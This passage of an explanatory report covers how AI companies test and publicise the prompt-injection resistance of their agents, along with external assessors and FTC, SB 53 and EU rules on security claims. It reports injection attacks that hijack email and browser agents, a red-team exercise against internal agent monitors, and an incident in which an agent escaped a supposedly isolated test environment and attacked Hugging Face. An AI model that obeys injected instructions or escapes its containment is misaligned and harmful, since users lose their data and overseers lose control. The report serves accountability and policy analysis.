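NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This could discourage employees who want to report a problem privately. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships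 over time.

### Whether any of this covers launched agents

None of OpenAI's four agreements, as announced, includes a test of whether a stranger's email can hijack ChatGPT's browsing agent. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the initial focus as alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. METR's November reports on Anthropic dealt with automated research. The closest work is a three-week exercise listed on METR's blog. A METR staff member attacked some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure agents internally, which protect Anthropic rather than its customers, and found several new vulnerabilities.

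Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the finished model, shortly before release, comes too late for some of the worst risks, because a model could do damage inside the company developing it long before customers get it. Apollo's example is an incident that summer in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

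The finished product matters most to someone choosing an email assistant, and an outsider can test it without working inside the company. Commissioned testers, competition organisers and uninvited researchers still do most of the public checking of launched agents. Unlike those groups, embedded staff could find out how many injection tests a company ran before it published one, and which vulnerability reports it closed and why. Neither company has announced that anyone will do this.

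### Keeping a claim accurate after launch

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing the model and the software around it. Anthropic's changes to where Cowork runs made earlier descriptions of the product's security misleading.

One proposal is to attach conditions to every finding and withdraw the finding automatically when they no longer hold, as in the last sentence of the Larkspur statement. Auditors would review slow-changing things such as management practices periodically, carry out a new review after a major release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for the rest. This would help with changes the company knows it has made, but not when the product stays the same and an attacker finds a new method.

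Running a stored set of attacks after every update takes little effort and would reveal a fix that had stopped working, but it can't establish that an agent is secure, for the reasons Nasr and colleagues demonstrated. Testing with skilled attackers who adapt is expensive, so a company might reasonably save it for new models and major changes to safeguards. The company should state which kind of test it ran most recently. Brave's experience with Comet is a good reason to repeat tests even after a fix appears to have worked.

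Corrections take even less effort. In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report. METR published both its original review and an updated one, and explained the differences so readers could see what had changed. Companies could handle security claims the same way. For example, Anthropic's help page for Claude in Chrome gave a lower attack success rate than the system card for the same model, and adding a dated correction would have taken a few minutes.

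Publishing incidents is harder because the company has to know about them, and a user like Dana, whose calendar went to the garden club, may never notice the theft. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that agents might keep records of what they read, why they acted and who approved it. An investigator could use such records to reconstruct the theft, but they would also contain a lot about Dana. The Forum lists monitoring that respects privacy as an unsolved problem.

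METR proposed in July 2026 that outsiders investigate serious incidents. The proposal has some precedent, since NPR reports that two outside evaluators investigated the Hugging Face attack. But both that incident and the investigation concerned a company's own systems, and customers have no comparable investigator if their agent leaks a file.

Companies can also misclassify outsiders' reports before anyone calls them incidents. Under its policy on vulnerability numbers, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within three business days and sends AI safety issues to separate channels. Many attacks on agents could count as either security or safety issues, which is why Anthropic misjudged Rehberger's first report. Such mistakes would be easier to spot if a company published how many reports it closed as out of scope, with a reason for each.

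### Secrecy and its costs

Companies object that detail helps attackers. They are right about the text of a working attack or the location of an unfixed flaw, such as the one PromptArmor published in Antigravity. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. Most security researchers would accept that delay, but it needs an end date, or a company can keep a finding unpublished by never fixing it.

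The argument is much weaker for the items in the Larkspur statement. An attacker learns little from the number of attempts or the version tested. The sentence about calendar invitations does reveal a weak spot, and the company might leave it out until it has a fix, but users couldn't protect themselves in the meantime. Even keeping a defence's design secret may help only a little, as it did in one of the experiments by Nasr and colleagues.

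Companies also keep information secret for commercial reasons, as with the redactions to METR's report. Brundage and colleagues accept that companies have legitimate secrets, and say that experts should see them and publish conclusions that others can rely on. They suggest a summarised or redacted report for the public and a full one for boards, executives and sometimes regulators.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the field isn't ready to rely on private audits. She is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, which has no settled methods of measurement. Financial auditors check accounts against established rules, but AI companies don't make "structured, standardized claims" that an auditor could cleanly verify. She argues that if the evidence stays private, other researchers can't find the mistakes in it, and good standards never develop. EconoTimes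 reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said of METR's work at Anthropic that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

For prompt injection, Cotra's position seems better. Measurement is immature here too, but the evidence is easier to share. A rival gains little from learning that attacks succeeded in 9 of 120 scenarios, and anyone can buy the product and try to reproduce the result. The attacks themselves could go in the restricted version of the report. Confidential audits would still be useful for things customers can't test, such as how the company handles vulnerability reports.

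### The penalty for candour

A company that follows all this advice may look worse than a competitor that publishes nothing. VentureBeat says Anthropic's 31.5% browser rate "looks like a liability" even though it came from the most thorough disclosure. Similarly, when Apollo, one of OpenAI's assessors, published the limits on its access, critics used them against OpenAI.

It is unknown how many sales companies lose by being candid about security. Anthropic kept publishing browser security figures after Willison called its first result catastrophic, so at least one company could evidently bear any loss. The loss may be worse for a small developer without an established reputation. Both kinds of company still have an incentive to choose an easy test.

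Buyers can weaken that incentive. VentureBeat suggests that requests for bids require vendors to have tested with an adaptive attacker and to have had someone outside the company try to break the product. It also tells buyers to set a pass mark and run their own injection test before deployment. Large organisations can do this, but a family choosing a browser extension can't. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits in public procurement, with the strictest rules for areas such as health and defence, and that insurers and investors help pay for checks on the auditors' work. They give no trial results for these recommendations.

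A shared test does more to help a company that publishes unflattering results, because rivals that publish nothing are scored too. Anthropic published the most alarming browser security figure of the spring, but by summer it had the best result on Gray Swan's benchmark, which tested models from several companies. A shared benchmark still needs a supply of new attacks, so that no developer gains an advantage from having trained on similar ones.

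## What the law requires of a company that makes security claims

A company that advertises an attack success rate for its agent needs evidence for the figure, though no general US law requires it to publish one. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can treat an unsupported advertising claim as a deceptive practice under Section 5 of the FTC Act.

### Evidence before the claim

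The FTC requires advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before they publish it, under a policy statement from the 1980s. Objective claims are those that evidence can support or refute, such as "blocks 99% of attacks," so the rule doesn't cover a slogan like "the assistant you'll love."

If an advertisement states or implies that a claim has a certain level of support, such as test results, the FTC expects the company to have at least that much. Otherwise, the agency decides how much support is needed by weighing factors such as the harm a false claim would do, the cost of getting evidence and what experts consider adequate. An agent with access to someone's inbox can do a lot of harm, and experts such as Nasr and colleagues don't regard tests with fixed attacks as adequate.

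A company can break this rule by making a claim without good evidence, even if the claim later proves true. It must have the evidence but doesn't have to publish it, so outside researchers gain little from the rule unless the FTC asks to see the evidence and acts on it.

### Zoom, Evolv and Workado

From at least June 2016, Zoom advertised that every meeting could use end-to-end encryption, which lets only the participants decrypt it, according to the FTC's *Zoom Video Communications, Inc.; Analysis to Aid Public Comment* (2020). The FTC alleged that Zoom kept keys that could have given it access too. Zoom had made a guarantee about how its system was designed, so the design alone was enough to contradict it. In January 2021, the FTC's commissioners voted three to two to approve a final order that requires Zoom to run a comprehensive security programme, have an outside assessor review it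 every two years, check updates for flaws before release and report data breaches.

Evolv sold AI-powered weapon scanners to schools and compared them favourably with metal detectors. Computing's *FTC moves against AI scanner company over deceptive claims* describes a seven-inch knife that passed through one of the scanners undetected in 2022 and was later used in a stabbing. The FTC's November 2024 settlement restricts what Evolv can claim about detecting weapons. According to the FTC, it also covers claims about test results, the use of AI, and speed and labour costs compared with metal detectors. PYMNTS's *FTC* adds that some schools could cancel their contracts, which usually ran for several years.

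Workado advertised that its tool could tell with "98 percent" accuracy whether a person or an AI had written a text. The FTC alleged that Workado had trained or adapted the underlying model only for academic writing, and that independent testing on general content found 53% accuracy. That is barely better than guessing if half of the texts came from AI. Under the FTC's final order, Workado can't make claims about how well such a tool works unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. It must also keep that evidence and email eligible customers about the settlement.

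Workado's case is the closest to the disputes about agents, because the company took a figure that may have been fair for one kind of material and claimed it for all kinds. All three companies settled, so no court decided whether their claims were deceptive. None paid a fine to the FTC, which usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 but can seek penalties if the company breaks an order.

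### The rule applied to an invented claim

Suppose the maker of Larkspur, the invented email agent from the previous section, advertises that "tests prove Larkspur blocks over 99% of prompt injection attacks". The following analysis is an illustration, not a legal finding about any real product.

The claim is objective, and because it cites tests, the company needs tests that establish the figure. In its November test, 48 of 6,000 attempts succeeded, so 99.2% failed. But the attackers hid instructions only in incoming email, and the company did not test attachments. The advertisement covers prompt injection in general, so the evidence is too narrow, as it was in Workado's case.

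With 50 tries, the test attackers succeeded in 7.5% of scenarios, but customers might also take the claim to mean that an attacker has less than a 1% chance of success. Whether omitting the 7.5% figure is misleading depends on how a reasonable customer would read the advertisement. The FTC considers the overall impression, so a caveat deep in a system card may not help.

Timing matters too. If the company had published the claim in October, before the test, the claim would have lacked a reasonable basis, even though the November results supported part of it. If the company changed the filters in December, the results would no longer apply to the product on sale. The company would be much safer with a narrower claim, such as "99.2% of attempts to hijack Larkspur 4.2 through text in emails failed in our November 2026 test".

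### The FTC's investigation of AI companies

A spokesperson confirmed that the FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers (Associated Press, *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers*, 2026). *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the inquiry also covers METR.

Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents on 14 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), which summarises further details from Curi's unnamed source, each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers marketing materials as well as security incidents and safeguards. FTC staff could use these documents to compare what a company advertised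 with what it knew, which outside critics can seldom do. The demands are for gathering evidence and do not mean that either company broke the law.

The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, seems readier to hold a company responsible for what it says about a product than for what customers might do with it. As a commissioner, he backed the Evolv complaint, whose first count concerns false and unsubstantiated claims about effectiveness (Ferguson, 2024, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). But he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews, and the agency cancelled its order against the company in 2025 under his leadership.

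Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson also rejected the idea that an agent's autonomy shields the company behind it. Ferguson gave the example of a tool that does what someone tells it to do. Prompt injection raises a harder question, because the instructions come from a stranger and neither the company nor the user wanted the result.

The FTC's proposed policy statement on AI, issued in July 2026, has little bearing on security claims. It concerns developers who make their models' answers less accurate, particularly in response to state laws (Inside Privacy, *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy*, 2026).

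State officials can also challenge security claims. In a multistate letter about the attack on Hugging Face, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) told OpenAI that it had failed to confirm that its "secure and isolated" testing environment was in fact secure or isolated. An agent had escaped through a software vulnerability and reached the internet. Although the letter concerned an internal test rather than a product, the officials expected OpenAI to have checked the description.

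### California's rule on false statements

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it and not mislead people about whether they do.

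The ban exempts a statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators added the good-faith exemption and cut the maximum from $10 million while revising the bill. The penalty clause names only the large developers, so a smaller one could break the rule on catastrophic risk without facing a fine under the act. The act also doesn't let California suspend a model, which the federal government did to Fable 5 with an export-control order.

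SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

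Ordinary prompt injection rarely comes close to SB 53's damage threshold. A hijacked agent may commit something like theft without oversight, but a stolen calendar or an unwanted resignation letter does far too little damage to qualify. Even if text on a public webpage hijacked 10,000 agents and the law counted this as one incident, the average loss would have to exceed $100,000 per user. A company could therefore exaggerate its browser agent's resistance to hidden text without violating SB 53, although the FTC's rule would still apply.

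Claims about Fable 5's safeguards are more likely to be covered, especially those about biological and chemical weapons. The act excludes risks from information that is publicly available in similar form, but only if the source is not a general-purpose AI model. Anthropic's argument that other AI models could produce the same results as a jailbroken Fable 5 would therefore not be enough to meet this exclusion. By contrast, Anthropic's severity scale for jailbreaks counts weaker AI models among the tools attackers already have.

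When large developers release a new model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators, which they can do in a system card. The act doesn't require them to publish a prompt injection rate.

The duty to report incidents is narrow as well. Most of the incidents SB 53 lists involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, and that its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, calls that a mistake. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI, which opposed an earlier version of the law, now wants a stronger one.

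AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares SB 53 with laws that New York and Illinois have passed on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting. Ziosi argues in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere.

### The Midas Project's allegation

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. In the system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI treated the model as having "High" hacking ability because it could not rule out that the model had reached that threshold.

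OpenAI's safety framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that The Midas Project alleged OpenAI had released such a model without these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this in the company's tests. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the company had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the wording was clear. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have resolved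 any ambiguity before the release, and that an earlier OpenAI model had led benchmarks for autonomous work.

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It did not say whether OpenAI had violated the act.

Ambiguity in the framework could help OpenAI defend its statements about its compliance, because the law makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. That exception does not cover the separate duty to follow the framework. If a court decided that the framework required the safeguards, OpenAI would still have violated that duty, even if it sincerely believed the framework didn't require them.

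The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, complained that SB 53 requires very little of companies, "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". Holding companies to their own plans gives them a reason to write vague ones. Companies can also change a plan if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### Reporting duties in the European Union

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires companies to report some security failures in connected software and devices sold in the EU, regardless of what the companies have advertised. It would normally cover a browser such as Comet, a browser extension or a desktop coding tool, along with any remote service that the maker provides and the product needs to work. It would mostly not cover a chatbot that people use only through a website.

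The EU's AI Act regulates models as well as finished systems. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries that risk. A voluntary code of practice, whose signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, explains how to meet those duties.

| | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act's code of practice |
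|---|---|---|
| Covers | Connected software and devices | The most capable general-purpose models |
| What triggers a report | Attackers exploiting a vulnerability, or a severe incident affecting the product's security | A serious incident involving the model, such as a death or major disruption to infrastructure |
| Deadline for the first report | 24 hours, with more detail within 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

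Under the Cyber Resilience Act as adopted in 2024, makers' reporting duties start on 11 September 2026 and most of their other duties start on 11 December 2027. The later duties include fixing vulnerabilities throughout a product's support period, supplying security updates and having a policy for coordinated disclosure.

A researcher's demonstration doesn't trigger the reporting duty on its own, because the duty requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw. Rehberger's attack on auto mode would not qualify. The tampered version of Cline is closer to what the act covers, but that incident happened before the reporting duty's start date.

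The act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, with no exception for weaknesses that the maker calls known issues or intended behaviour. This could make it harder for companies to dismiss reports. It is less clear how the act applies to a model's general tendency to follow hidden instructions, which no update can fully remove.

Under the AI Act's code, the theft of one user's emails would seldom count as a serious incident. The Cyber Resilience Act is more likely to help someone in Dana's position, because a maker must also inform affected users when a vulnerability is exploited, but only once it learns of the attack.

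### What changes when a company has investors to inform

A company that offers shares to the public in the United States must describe its material risks in a registration statement. Investors can sue over a materially false statement or omission in that document, and the company can be liable even for an honest mistake. Securities fraud rules also cover the company's other public statements, if it knowingly or recklessly misleads investors.

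A company can face a fraud claim over security statements on a webpage written for customers. After hackers hid malicious code in updates from the software company SolarWinds, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company over its filings and a "security statement" on its website. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the case, including the claims about risk warnings in the filings, but allowed the fraud claim over the website statement to proceed. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether that statement was fraudulent.

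A risk warning can mislead if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors pursue a claim against Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet's filings had warned of security problems in general terms without disclosing a privacy flaw it had already found.

Before its 2026 securities filing, Anthropic had reported successful prompt injections in its system cards and admitted a missed risk in its account of the Cowork leak. Any filing that treated such attacks as purely hypothetical would contradict those disclosures.

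A broad warning in a filing would still reveal little about how secure an agent is. Companies list every risk they can think of in filings to protect themselves, whereas they write product posts to persuade people to use the product. Staff remarks such as "defeating the lethal trifecta" could also become relevant in a lawsuit, although courts often dismiss vague boasts as statements that no reasonable investor would rely on.
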